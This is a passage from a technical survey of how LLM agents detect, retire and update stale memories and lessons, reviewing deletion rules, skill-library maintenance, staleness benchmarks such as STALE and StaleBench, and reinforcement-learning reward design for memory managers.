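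### Deleting records by use and by results

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues tested deletion on three agents. One wrote code to answer questions about health records, another predicted a car's path and the third classified attacks on a network. The agents stored complete records of past tasks, which the software retrieved as examples for similar tasks. Most experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

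The agents closely followed the examples they retrieved, including the bad ones. On health records, an agent with a fixed set of 100 records answered 16.9% of questions correctly. An agent that also stored every task it attempted answered 13.0% correctly, because it copied its own errors and then stored the copies. When it stored only the tasks it got right, accuracy rose to 38.9%.

Xiong and colleagues then added two deletion rules. Deletion by use removes a record if the agent retrieved it no more than $\alpha$ times in a given period. Deletion by results removes a record that the agent has retrieved more than $n$ times if the average score of those tasks is no higher than $\beta$:

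$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{m=1}^{k}\Phi(q_m,e_m)\le\beta,\qquad k>n,$$

where $k$ is the number of retrievals and $\Phi$ is a judge's score for the task $q_m$ and the agent's attempt $e_m$. One version of the judge compared each attempt with the right answer. The other was a language model that had to assess the attempt without it. The same judge decided which records to store in the first place. The table gives the percentage of tasks that the agents completed correctly.

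| Judge and deletion rule | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, no deletion | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |
| Right answers, by use | 39.0 | 50.9 | 61.8 |
| Right answers, by results | 42.7 | 51.8 | 67.7 |
| Right answers, both rules | 42.9 | 49.8 | 63.5 |
| Language model, no deletion | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Language model, by use | 30.3 | 36.4 | 59.6 |
| Language model, by results | 32.0 | 34.0 | 53.1 |
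| Language model, both rules | 29.5 | 35.6 | 53.8 |

Deleting records based on their results helped all three agents when the judge had the right answers. When the judge was a language model, deletion gained less than a point on health records and lost 7.6 points on network attacks. The network attack agent ended up with slightly more records than it had without deletion (1,115 against 1,083), so the loss came from which records it kept rather than how many. Deployed agents rarely have the right answers, which is a good reason to archive records instead of deleting them.

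Deletion by use removed between 60% and 85% of the records and never lowered accuracy by more than 1.5 points. It saves space effectively, but average accuracy is a poor measure of performance on rare tasks. In the deployment agent's store, this rule would delete the yearly certificate procedure.

The paper is unclear about how the combined rule works. Its formula multiplies the two tests, so the agent would delete a record only if it failed both, and the store should be larger than under either rule alone. But the combined rule usually left the smallest store, with 248 health records compared with 302 for deletion by use. The results fit a rule that deletes a record if it fails either test.

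These experiments are better evidence about bad records than about stale ones. To simulate changing conditions, Xiong and colleagues sorted the tasks into three groups and presented one group after another. This was virtual drift, because the right answers stayed the same. Accuracy generally stayed close to what it was without the shift. If the right answers changed, deleting records based on their results would be as slow as other methods that use lifetime averages. With $\beta$ at one half, a record that had helped 20 times would need 20 failures in a row before the agent deleted it.

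### SkillOps: retiring only what has a duplicate

*SkillOps*, the system that stores skills as contracts, maintains a whole skill library between tasks. It scores each skill on how often it helps, whether it duplicates another, whether its output suits the skills that use it, how often it fails and whether it checks its own result. It then merges, repairs or retires skills, or adds missing checks and converters.

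SkillOps retires a skill only if its usefulness is low and the library contains a duplicate. Like footprint deletion, this rule protects the agent's abilities but keeps a stale skill that has no substitute. SkillOps tries to repair such a skill once its failure rate is high enough.

The experiments used ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, and counted a plan as successful only if it matched the reference plan exactly. Seven agents received a library of 200 skills before and after maintenance.

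| Agent | Success before | Success after | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword and similarity search combined | 38.2% | 41.1% | 2.9 |
| SkillWeaver, which repairs its own skills | 41.3% | 43.8% | 2.5 |
| Similarity search | 32.3% | 33.4% | 1.1 |
| Keyword search | 41.8% | 42.8% | 1.0 |
| Planner that follows links between skills | 42.8% | 43.6% | 0.8 |
| Planner that asks a language model to rank skills | 49.8% | 50.3% | 0.5 |
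| ReAct, which receives the whole library as text | 11.9% | 11.9% | 0.0 |

Maintenance helped most when the agent relied on search to choose its skills, and hardly at all when a language model was already filtering them. Even the largest gain is uncertain. Each figure comes from 555 runs, so the difference between two figures has a standard error of about 2.9 points if the runs are independent, and possibly less because both versions faced the same tasks.

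*SkillOps* also has its own planner, which succeeded 79.5% of the time. Without retirement, its success rate fell to 73.2%. Another step passed risk along the links between skills, so that doubts about one skill raised doubts about those that depended on it. Removing that step made almost no difference, lowering the success rate only to 79.0%. According to the paper, this was because the planner didn't yet use the checks that the step added.

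Maintenance can also duplicate work that an agent already does. SkillWeaver used slightly more tokens at some library sizes after SkillOps maintained the library. The paper suggests that SkillOps had removed damaged skills that SkillWeaver would otherwise have repaired, so SkillWeaver requested extra context instead.

### Checking notes against the original record

The Anthropic article on agent memory describes dreaming, which lets Claude compare its notes with the logs of the sessions they came from. This can help in one of the Pokémon games. 机器之心 describes a stretch where the player has to cross Mt. Moon, a cave system with its entrance in the west and its exit in the east. A one-way drop near the entrance returns the player to the road leading to the cave.

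Claude used a Pokémon Center as a landmark and wrongly noted that it was on the eastern side of Mt. Moon. When Claude left the building, it concluded that it had crossed the mountain, marked Mt. Moon as done and walked off the drop. Its navigation tool didn't show the drop, so Claude decided that it had only gone too far west. It fell back to the earlier road three times, retreated to the previous city and never reached the next one.

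Anthropic then ran the review on the folder that contained the false note. Claude compared the note with the session logs and corrected the error. With the corrected notes, it crossed Mt. Moon and reached the next city. This single pair of games shows that a review can correct a false note, but not how often it does.

The false note was wrong from the start, and old logs are much better evidence of that kind of error than of staleness. If the deployment agent checked its March note against the March log, it would find that the default login did fail. It would learn that the note was stale only if a later log recorded the change, for example because the agent had opened a file that named the new login service.

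A log can also support a false lesson. In another game, Fable 5 threw seven balls at a fish-like creature without catching it, then changed the timing of its button presses and caught it. It wrote a note to change the timing after three failures. Catches in this game depend largely on chance, so one success is weak evidence that the new timing helped. Anyone checking the note against the log would find that they match and keep the note. Claude would have to try both timings many times to find out whether the change made a difference.

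### Keeping records instead of lessons

A more radical approach is to store no lessons and have the agent search its raw records when it needs to. A record such as "the default login failed on March 12" stays true even if the login service changes, so there is less to retire. There are also no summaries for the model to damage by rewriting.

Two experiments described earlier support this approach. Zhang and colleagues' model solved more puzzles with raw records than with lessons it kept updating, and Wang and colleagues' agent did better when it stored only records.

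But the agent then has to do more work for every task. If each deployment log is 20,000 tokens long and the agent reads five logs, it uses 100,000 tokens before it starts the task, whereas the March note takes fewer than 20. The agent also has to draw the lesson from the logs again each time, and it may draw a different one.

Accurate records can still mislead an agent about the present. In June, a search for past deployments would return about a dozen from March, April and May, all successful and all with the old login option. The agent has no lesson to retire, but it still has to work out that these successes came before the change. It can do that if the logs include the version of the login service.

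Practical experience is less encouraging than the two experiments. In *Agentics*, theahura (2026) reports that agents did no better on software tasks when they could search their past sessions, as long as they had other sources of context. theahura's company had built a product around such searches, so the finding goes against its interest, though the opening summary gives no figures. The company also found little benefit in automatically extracting improvements from the sessions unless a person was involved, so the result doesn't favor stored lessons either.

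Anthropic's models benefited from written notes in a test where they answered a series of questions about a database and learned the right answer after each one. Most agents get much poorer feedback. In *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)*, a Korean summary of the article, 박정환 (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.655 without memory and 0.838 with it. 机器之心 reports that Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 lost most of the benefit when Anthropic told them to record only failures.

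Searching the originals also works well alongside a written summary. Over 128 sessions, Claude built a set of linked pages about some 350,000 documents from Stainless, a software company that Anthropic had bought. Anthropic graded Claude's answers to 25 questions against a list of criteria. Claude met 48% of the criteria with the pages alone, 53% with search alone and 61% with both. Using both also took about 20,000 fewer tokens per question than search alone, though building the pages first took a lot of computing. On 24 questions about company mergers, Claude scored 87% with the pages and 73% with search alone. More than half of those questions required several documents.

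The pages did not clearly help on a task where searching a single document usually found the answer. In another case, Claude summarized ten documents totaling 115 kilobytes in 68 pages totaling 203 kilobytes. These were fixed collections of company documents, but an agent's own logs contain more repetition and mistakes.

A sensible compromise is to write lessons only for situations that come up often, link each lesson to the records it is based on, and leave everything else in the logs. A note about a weekly deployment saves enough reading to justify keeping it current, but a note about a one-off data migration probably doesn't. If a similar job comes up, the agent can still find the log.

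## Knowing that a memory is out of date and acting on it

An agent can know that something in its memory is out of date and still act on it. Suppose the deployment agent reads in June that the default login works again, but its March note is still in the memory store. If somebody asks whether the default login fails, the agent may correctly answer no. If somebody asks for a script that runs every deployment with the old option, it may write one without mentioning the change. If the next request is to deploy the web service, it may follow the note. Experiments in 2026 found that answering questions correctly, pointing out that a request is based on outdated information, and acting on the new information are partly separate abilities, so an agent can pass a test of one and fail the others.

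### STALE: three questions about one change

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses 400 histories of conversations between a user and an assistant, some as long as 150,000 tokens, with three questions about each. Every history contains one change that the user never states outright. Language models wrote the scenarios, and experts checked and edited them.

In a direct conflict, the old and new statements concern the same thing, as when a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities in a new Portland apartment. In a propagated conflict, a change in one thing undermines a belief about another. For example, if a user who cycles to work mentions a broken leg, that rules out the old commute even though the user says nothing about commuting. The March note can go stale this way, because an announcement about a new login service won't mention the agent's notes.

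| Ability | Question about the cyclist | A correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing the change | Does the user still cycle to work? | Says no, because of the injury |
| Resisting a false premise | The user rides every day, so can you plan the bike's maintenance? | Points out that the user can't ride at the moment |
| Changing behavior | How should I commute this week? | Suggests something other than cycling |

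A language model graded the answers and agreed with human graders 95.8% of the time. The table below gives the percentage of correct answers. The row for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from the project's code page, *STALE and CUP-Mem*, by icedreamc. LightMem and CUPMEM are memory systems, and both ran on GPT-4o-mini.

| System | Recognize: direct | Recognize: propagated | Resist: direct | Resist: propagated | Behave: direct | Behave: propagated | Overall |
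|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0 | 69.0 | 30.0 | 14.0 | 71.0 | 55.0 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.0 | 42.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 39.0 | 23.0 | 31.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.5 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 9.0 | 42.5 | 36.5 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.0 | 9.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 29.0 | 17.0 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30.0 | 9.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.0 | 1.5 | 8.7 |
| LightMem | 52.5 | 21.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 23.5 | 7.5 | 17.8 |
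| CUPMEM | 91.0 | 89.0 | 78.0 | 75.0 | 32.0 | 43.0 | 68.0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro recognized 92% of the direct changes but resisted only 30% of the questions that assumed the old state. Some of that gap may come from the questions themselves, since going along with one can be harmless. For example, a person with a broken leg still owns a bike, so a plan for maintaining it does no harm. But Gemini also changed its behavior less often than it recognized the change.

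An agent can also adapt to a change without recognizing it. Claude Opus 4.6 adapted to 36.5% of the propagated changes but recognized 21% when asked directly, so in at least 15% of those scenarios it acted on a change that it failed to report.

Chao and colleagues traced where LightMem went wrong. When new evidence arrived, LightMem retrieved three stored entries to compare it with, which included the outdated one in 60.5% of cases. It marked only 3.3% of those outdated entries as needing an update, so the old and new versions stayed in the store together. Later, when a question called for changed behavior, LightMem retrieved the new evidence 67.8% of the time but still failed in 78.6% of those cases, so better retrieval wouldn't have fixed most of the failures.

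### CUPMEM: deciding when the evidence arrives

Chao and colleagues' own system, CUPMEM, decides which memories are still valid before anyone asks a question:

1. After each conversation, a language model extracts possible changes in the user's situation.
2. CUPMEM collects older entries that a change might affect. It searches the category that changed and related categories, so a move to another city also brings up the user's commute.
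3. The model decides whether to keep each entry, mark it as stale, replace it or mark the current state as unknown.
4. When a question comes in, the answering model treats active entries as current and stale ones as history. If the current state is unknown, CUPMEM stops the model from assuming the old one.

The second step is a guess at dependencies that a truth maintenance system would have recorded. It relies on a fixed list of categories from personal life, so a coding agent would need a different list.

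CUPMEM raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. Most of the gain came from recognizing changes and resisting false premises. It scored 32% on changed behavior for direct conflicts and 43% for propagated ones, well below Gemini 3.1 Pro with no memory system. CUPMEM cost about $0.37 per scenario, compared with $0.02 for LightMem.

The small model may explain much of the weak behavior. *TRACE* reports that CUPMEM with a stronger Qwen model scored 80.6% overall and 75% on changed behavior in 60 scenarios with propagated conflicts. The test had a different format, in which an agent rejoined a team after an absence, so the scores aren't directly comparable. CUPMEM used about two million tokens per scenario, four times as many as TRACE's own method, which scored 58.9%.

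### Why outdated behavior is hard to catch

A common way to check an answer is to list its claims and compare each one with the evidence. Sun and He (2026), in *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, found that this works poorly for open-ended requests. Their checking models found 44% to 100% of outdated assumptions when the question or answer stated them, but only 6% to 38% when the request was open-ended. For example, a weekend plan for a user who has left Seattle can be full of Seattle outings without stating that the user lives there.

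Sun and He's system, StateAuditor, also works in the other direction, listing what has changed in the user's life and testing the draft answer against each change. Before a change can trigger a rewrite, ordinary code checks that the quoted evidence exists and that the new evidence is later than the old. With Claude Sonnet 5 writing the drafts, StateAuditor scored 73.6% on the full STALE test, compared with 68.6% for an earlier version. A control with the same evidence and number of model calls scored 69.2%, so most of the gain came from the list of changes. StateAuditor did not improve scores on a harder set of scenarios that Sun and He had Claude write.

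An agent's software could run a similar check before each action, testing whether the planned command relies on any lesson retired since the last deployment. This should be easier than checking a weekend plan, because any command that uses the old login option must include the option's name.

Newer models still have trouble with outdated preferences. Genies' *When Memory Spans Months* describes Memora, a test that uses simulated conversations spanning up to three months and deducts points for using outdated information. In a manual review of errors by earlier systems, 64% of the bad recommendations came from failing to drop an old preference. Genies later tested four newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, on one simulated user. After three months of conversations, their recommendations scored between 48 and 73 out of 100. These scores also reflect problems other than outdated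 preferences, because much of a three-month history doesn't fit in the model's context.

### An obsolete statement beside the current one

The errors in STALE could have several causes, such as long histories or changes that are hard to infer. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues, 2026) removed most of these difficulties by giving a model four short numbered statements and telling it that a higher-numbered statement replaces a lower one about the same fact. One version had the current statement and three unrelated ones. The other swapped one of the unrelated statements for the obsolete one.

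Both models answered all 74 questions correctly when the current statement appeared with only unrelated ones. The swap cut Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy to 44.6% (33 questions) and Qwen3-14B's to 87.8% (65 questions). In all 50 new errors, the models gave the obsolete answer.

When Poikarayil and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B about 34 retrieved statements instead of four, its accuracy on a set of 100 questions fell from 45% to 32%, even though the current statement was always among them.

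The experiment can't show that age alone caused the errors, because the "current" statements were invented and often false in the real world, while the obsolete ones were often true. In one case, the model had to answer that Thomas Kyd wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*, after an earlier statement had correctly named Pierre Beaumarchais. The models may have been falling back on what they learned in training. That could also happen with lessons about software, because older methods have had more time to appear in training text.

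### Which stale notes a model follows

In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) studied four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. In a typical scenario, a calendar shows that a meeting is in Room B, while a stored note puts it in Room A. When the note was plainly old, the smallest model followed it 19% of the time and the others never did. Hu and Ramachandran then made the note look more plausible, for example by dating it later than the calendar entry. In the most misleading version, the smallest model followed the note 63% of the time and the largest followed it every time.

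They varied four features of the note separately. The table gives the average change, in percentage points, in how often each model followed the stale note.

| Change to the stale note | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the label that identifies it as a note | +23 | +39 | +30 | +32 |
| Date it later than the current information | +26 | +15 | +52 | +56 |
| Attribute it to an official source | +13 | +11 | +12 | +14 |
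| Put it before the current information | +22 | −1 | −14 | −11 |

A date one day later was enough to produce the jump. The larger models also read dates more accurately, which may be why a false date misled them more. A note dated after the calendar entry looks just like a real change of room, so following it isn't obviously a mistake in reasoning. Memory software could create false dates by accident. If an agent tidies its March note in June and saves it with the new date, the note will look more recent than an announcement from the week before.

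Two larger Llama models were also much more likely to follow notes with later dates. The effect of position was less consistent, since the smallest Llama model didn't show the increase that the smallest Qwen model did. None of these models had more than 8 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence of how often the best models of late 2026 make this mistake.

In a second set of scenarios, the models followed stale notes 92% to 100% of the time. They had no information besides the note, which makes the high rate less worrying. An agent in that position can only check the note or ask somebody.

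### Correct memories that agents don't use

Agents can also fail to use a current memory they have already retrieved. In *When Does Memory Help?*, agents used software tools to handle customer support, computer operations and personal errands. A customer might agree to a partial refund in one session, renegotiate the amount in another and ask for the payment in a third. In such cases, GPT-4.1-mini did not use 45% of the correct values it had retrieved. The true share is probably lower, because the scoring program missed some values that the agent had reformatted.

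In the logs, old and new values appeared side by side in the agent's context, and the agent sometimes picked the old one, averaged the two or asked the user. Memories that overwrote old values avoided most of these problems. Across three models, agents using them succeeded on 70% to 100% of tasks with updated facts, compared with 30% to 95% for retrieval from past sessions. Combining the two worked less well than overwriting alone, because retrieval brought the old values back. The pattern was the same for Claude Sonnet 5 on customer support, with success rates of 75% for retrieval, 90% for the combination and 100% for overwriting.

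Some refusals to act on a memory may be sensible. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on only 75% of the refund tasks even with complete transcripts of the earlier sessions. It often quoted the right amount but declined to pay, because the only evidence for the new amount was its own messages repeating what the customer had said. This counted as a failure on the benchmark, but a company worried about fraud might prefer the refusal.

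*When Memory Lies* tested what happens after an agent finds its stale memories. The agent had to cross a grid of ice with deadly holes. Its memory described each square as safe or dangerous, but some squares had since changed. The agent could also read the current state of the whole grid. The table gives GPT-4o's results when clusters of squares had changed.

| Memory | Reached the goal | Died |
|---|---|---|
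| None | 28.8% | 28.0% |
| All entries, including stale ones | 14.4% | 74.4% |
| Entries left after the model removed those it judged stale | 32.8% | 31.6% |

Replacing the model's judgments with perfect labels changed the success rate by at most two points, which wasn't statistically significant. The study reports that GPT-4o sometimes stepped into a hole even after the filter had removed the entry that listed the square as safe. Those deaths came from poor planning, so better detection wouldn't have prevented them. Qwen3.6-Plus planned much better and died only 12% of the time with the unfiltered memory.

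The grid was also an unusually unfavorable test of memory because the agent could see every square. An accurate memory added nothing, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best with no memory. A deployed agent, however, usually can't see the current state of everything its lessons depend on.

### Removing stale items or labeling them

Once an agent has identified a stale item, its software can keep the item out of the model's context or show it with a label. *StaleBench* compares two memory stores on 468 real facts that had changed, such as which team an athlete plays for. Both stores returned the same current statement as their first result for every question, but one also returned the older versions, which the other had overwritten. Hu and Ramachandran made a similar comparison with their notes.

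| Model and test | Stale item visible, no label | Visible, with dates or sources | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, *StaleBench* | 32.7% | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| GLM-4.6, *StaleBench* | 68.4% | 95.7% | 97.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, Hu and Ramachandran | 49% | 79% | 95% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Hu and Ramachandran | 43% | 72% | 100% |
| Qwen3-4B, Hu and Ramachandran | 37% | 90% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B, Hu and Ramachandran | 41% | 95% | 100% |

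Leaving a stale item visible without a label was by far the worst choice. Labeling the item recovered most of the loss, and removing it did at least as well for every model. However, these tests gave removal an advantage, because the software nearly always had correct information about which item was stale.

Labels need accurate dates, and the software has to use them. Graphiti, a memory product, marks outdated facts when it stores new ones, but its default search ignores the marks. In *StaleBench*, a model using Graphiti's results answered 59.3% of questions correctly, and 89.3% when the search put valid facts first.

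Removing outdated memories fails when the model misjudges which ones are outdated. *StaleBench* also tested a method called ERASE, in which a model edits or deletes stored facts as news arrives. When Qwen2.5-14B made these decisions, it deleted some facts that the news hadn't mentioned. For 13.3% of the facts, the results contained no version at all.

Removing old memories can also worsen answers to questions that need the history. *MoM* (2026) describes a system that drops older versions of a memory before answering. On a broad set of 500 questions, this lowered accuracy from 52.6% to 45.6%, because the system treated separate events as updates of each other. For example, a user who asks how many films they have watched needs all the entries, not only the latest. When the system first used the question to decide whether to drop anything, accuracy was 51.8%, and outdated answers to questions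 about updated facts still fell from 27.4% to 17.7%.

Archiving fits this evidence best because it keeps retired items out of the context for current tasks but leaves them available for questions about the past. If the evidence against an item is uncertain, labeling it is better, since the model can still use the item after checking it.

### How far the findings apply to lessons

Almost all of these experiments concern facts, which are easier to replace than lessons. When an athlete changes teams, the new team replaces the old one, but when a lesson goes stale, there may be no new lesson yet. That is why keeping only the newest value worked for updated facts but not for changing tools in the tests by Zhou and colleagues.

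Labels may also help less with lessons than with facts. A date lets a model choose between two statements about the same team, but the date on a lesson doesn't show whether anything the lesson depends on has changed. In the *Experience Rot* experiments, adding the service's version to the memory file offset only a small part of the harm from outdated experience. A useful label for the March note would therefore include the consequence: "The default login has worked since June 10. Do not use the old option."

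A lesson may be harder to ignore than a fact because it is worded as a command. Xu and Wu's coding agents, for example, usually followed outdated instructions when these conflicted with the code. This is a reason to leave retired lessons out of the instructions rather than label them as retired, since a model may follow the command and overlook the label.

However, an agent that follows a stale lesson can sometimes recover. If the service rejects the old login option, the agent receives an error and can try the default login, whereas a model that gives an outdated answer to a question usually gets no such signal. The *STALE* questions allow no second attempt, so they may overstate how often a working agent would fail permanently. They are a better guide to lessons that fail without an error, such as one that sends a payment to an old account.

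## Training agents to judge when a lesson has expired

Most of the systems described so far use a fixed rule or a general-purpose model to judge whether a lesson still applies. An operator could instead train a model for this task on many histories in which some lessons stop applying and others don't. For the March note, the model would take as input the note, the recent results and any news about the login service. It would then choose whether to keep, narrow, archive, replace or test the note.

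Later tasks in the same history show whether the choice was good. If the model keeps a stale note, the next deployment fails, and if it archives one that still applies, the agent has to work out the login again. Reinforcement learning turns these results into a numerical reward and adjusts the model's weights to make choices that led to high rewards more likely.

### Credit for a choice made months earlier

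Many of these systems train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model attempts the same history several times, and each attempt $i$ with reward $R_i$ gets an advantage, which measures how much better it did than the rest of the group:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}.$$

If three of eight attempts score 1 and the others score 0, each success has an advantage of about 1.29 and each failure about −0.77. In *Agentic Memory* (2026), Yu, Yao and colleagues apply each attempt's final advantage to all its steps. So if an attempt succeeds even though the agent deleted a useful lesson, training makes that deletion more likely too.

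Longer histories make the problem worse. *Mem-T* (Yue, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that carry out hundreds of memory operations over about 500 turns before they receive a single score of 0 or 1. *Hindsight Memory-PRM* (2026) models the final score as the sum of contributions from $K$ operations, where the contributions are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Each operation then accounts for $1/K$ of the variance in the score. With 100 operations, that is 1%, so it takes many attempts to detect the effect of retiring one lesson.

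Rewarding only immediate results would avoid the wait but teach the agent the wrong thing. If the agent deletes its yearly certificate procedure in March, its memory store shrinks and nothing goes wrong until the certificate expires. In *VitaBench*, Yu and Hu (2026) measured how often the best choice depends on how far ahead one looks. They simulated customer-service histories of 120 episodes and copied the memory store at each decision point. In each copy they took a different action (keep the memory, compress it, merge it with related ones or delete it), then replayed the same later events. They valued each action by its expected reward over all the remaining episodes, counting task success minus a penalty for memory use. In 56.5% of states, the best action over the next five episodes differed from the best action over all 120. The exact percentage is weak evidence about real agents, because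 Yu and Hu chose the simulation's settings partly to make such decisions matter.

Copying a real agent to try five possible actions at each of 20 decision points, then running 50 later tasks after each action, would require 5,000 task runs for one history. Sampling may be enough. In Yu and Hu's simpler simulation, a policy trained with full branching scored 208, while one trained on only the most sensitive half of the decision points, with three sampled continuations, scored 216. A policy trained on the next episode alone scored 56. *Learning What to Remember* (2026) reports a similar pattern for extracting information from long documents. The only version that consistently beat having no memory was the one that credited each rewrite of the memory for its effect on later passages.

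Yue and colleagues use a method that needs less computation. They credit a memory operation if it processed the evidence for a later answer, and add a small bonus if the agent retrieved the resulting entry. This method suits writing memories better than retiring them, because an agent can't retrieve an entry it has deleted, and a good deletion helps by preventing an error.

### Supersede: a reward for the current fact

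Tests of outdated memory, such as the one by Chao and colleagues, usually score finished models. *Supersede* (Patel, 2026) introduces an environment that can train models as well as test them. The agent reads several short sessions one at a time and rewrites its notes after each one, within a length limit (300 characters in the main tests). It can't reread earlier sessions, so it must answer a question at the end from its notes alone. In one sample history, the user buys a Mazda, replaces it with a Kia and then a Lexus, and talks about unrelated things in between. The agent must then say which car the user drives now.

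The reward is

$$r=r_{\text{cur}}+\lambda\,r_{\text{stale}},$$

where $r_{\text{cur}}$ is 1 if the answer gives the current value and $r_{\text{stale}}$ is −1 if it asserts an old one. The reported training used only $r_{\text{cur}}$, so "Mazda" earned 0, the same as "I don't know."

Patel trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 2,000 generated histories. The model's average reward rose from 0.66 to 0.97, and the run ended at step 175 because nearly every attempt in each group succeeded. When all the attempts in a group score the same, their advantages are zero and the model learns nothing more from them.

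The test outside the training distribution used 78 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark of long conversations in which updates are less explicit. The model answered 7 correctly before training (9.0%) and 13 after (16.7%). A gain of six questions in one run is weak evidence, and Patel acknowledges that it has not been shown to be statistically significant.

Patel also argues that neither a bigger model nor a bigger memory solves the problem. The evidence on memory size is suggestive. GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy fell from 68% to 28% when the conversations grew from about 2 sessions to 48, and it stayed at 28% with 24 times as much room for notes, though on only 25 questions. The claim about models is too strong, because a stronger model did help. With the same 300 characters for notes, GPT-5.4 answered 77% of questions correctly and GPT-4.1-mini 63%, though GPT-5.4 reached 92% with the full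 conversation.

It is also unclear how much the training taught about retirement. When GPT-5.4 was asked where a friend called Rachel had moved, it answered that it had no information about her. It had lost the fact rather than kept an old version, and a reward for giving the current value trains a model to avoid both errors. In the sample histories the newest value is always right, and all 78 test questions concern information that was updated. A model that always trusted the newest statement would therefore do well in training, and the test wouldn't reveal that it was doing so.

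### Agents trained to manage a whole memory store

Other researchers have trained models more generally to add, update and delete memories. *Memory-R1* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained a memory manager on 152 questions about long conversations. *Mem-α* (Wang, Takanobu and colleagues, 2025) used a wider mix of conversations, documents and classification tasks. Yu, Yao and colleagues trained their agent, AgeMem, on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions with supporting facts. *SkillOS* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trained a curator to edit a library of skills that another model uses to carry out tasks.

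| System | Main reward | Reward for updating or deleting | What the results show about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory-R1 | Exactly correct answers | None | Examples of single decisions |
| Mem-α | Correct answers | A model checks that each operation makes sense | Nothing on contradictions, which the training data left out |
| AgeMem | Task score from a model acting as judge | A bonus for any update or deletion | How often each happened |
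| SkillOS | Success on later related tasks | A model rates the quality of the edits | How often each happened |

Yan and colleagues' examples are of false retirement. A user adopted a dog called Buddy and later another called Scout. An untrained manager, which had only been given instructions, treated the second adoption as a contradiction and deleted the record of Buddy. The trained manager combined the two facts. In another conversation, the untrained manager deleted the record of a user's fondness for turtles after learning that she was allergic to them.

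AgeMem's bonus is the most questionable of these rewards. It equals 1 if the agent updates or deletes anything and 0 otherwise, so deleting a sound lesson earns as much as deleting a stale one. Training raised deletions from 0.00 to 0.08 per episode for one model and from 0.00 to 0.22 for another, but the paper doesn't report how many were correct. The full reward produced better answers than a reward for answers alone (0.544 against 0.509), but it adds several rewards at once, so the comparison doesn't isolate the bonus's effect.

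Ouyang and colleagues come closest to rewarding good maintenance, because later tasks test the curator's edits. When they replaced groups of related tasks with random sequences, success on household tasks fell from 61.2% to 57.3%. Deletions stayed rare throughout training. Each training group starts with an empty library and the rules of the household tasks don't change, so the curator has faulty or redundant skills to remove but hardly any stale ones. *EASE* (2026), a later system, trains its curator on streams of ten related tasks with similar rewards.

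*AtomMem* (2026) shows that a model can learn little about deletion from such data. Training made its agent delete more often, yet disabling deletion barely changed the agent's scores. The paper attributes the small change to tasks in which facts accumulate without conflicting. *Hindsight Memory-PRM* excludes deletion and keeps old versions behind the new ones.

### What a training set needs

A training set for teaching agents to retire lessons should include situations where simple habits fail. The table lists five kinds of situation and, for each, the shortcut a model could learn if that kind were missing.

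| Situation | Example | Shortcut without it |
|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs | Two histories include the same upgrade of the login service. In one the default login now works, and in the other it still fails | Retire lessons after every upgrade |
| Noise that imitates change | The agent rereads an old page, written before March, that says the default login works | Always trust the newest statement |
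| Conditions that return | The company goes back to the old login service in July | Treat a retired lesson as wrong forever |
| Avoidance rules that need a retest | Somebody has repaired a banned file converter without announcing it | Keep any rule that causes no failures |
| Protective rules in quiet periods | Asking before deleting email prevents no loss for six months, then saves an important message | Retire any rule that nothing seems to need |

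The training data should also include the opposite of each situation. Some banned converters should still be broken, because a model that saw only repaired ones would learn to retest everything. The model also needs examples of protective rules that have expired. Otherwise it would learn to keep them all, even after the email service had introduced a reliable way to recover deleted messages.

In *MemHarness*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that compares each retrieved lesson with the situation it came from, then uses, adapts or rejects it. They rewarded the agent only for completing the task, apart from a small bonus for correct formatting. To test it on matched pairs, which its training had not included, they had a language model make small edits to 1,000 situations so that the retrieved lesson no longer applied.

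On household tasks, the edits raised rejections only from 0.6% to 6.4%, and the agent still passed along 37.3% of the lessons unchanged. On shopping tasks, rejections rose from 72.1% to 78.8%, so the agent rejected most lessons whether or not they applied. Some edits may have left a lesson partly useful, but rewarding success alone seems to have made the agent only slightly sensitive to whether a lesson applied. The agent still succeeded 85.9% of the time in household layouts it hadn't seen in training, compared with 83.0% when the researchers switched its memory off. Pairs of edited and unedited cases would probably be more useful for training the agent than for testing it afterwards.

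Agents need long task histories in training to learn to keep protective rules. If a harm threatens 1% of tasks, a history of ten tasks has a 90% chance of containing none, so an agent that dropped the rule would usually save a little time and get a higher reward. Trainers can lengthen the histories or place a rare danger near the end of some of them.

### What each mistake should cost

The reward also has to reflect that some mistakes are worse than others. Let $p$ be the probability that a lesson is stale, and suppose that a false retirement costs 1 and keeping a stale lesson costs 4. Retiring the lesson then costs $1-p$ on average, and keeping it costs $4p$. Retiring is better if

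$$1-p<4p,\qquad\text{that is, if } p>0.2.$$

An agent that considers the March note 30% likely to be stale should therefore retire it, even though the note is probably sound. In general, if $F$ is the cost of a false retirement and $S$ the cost of keeping a stale lesson, the threshold is

$$p^*=\frac{F}{F+S}.$$

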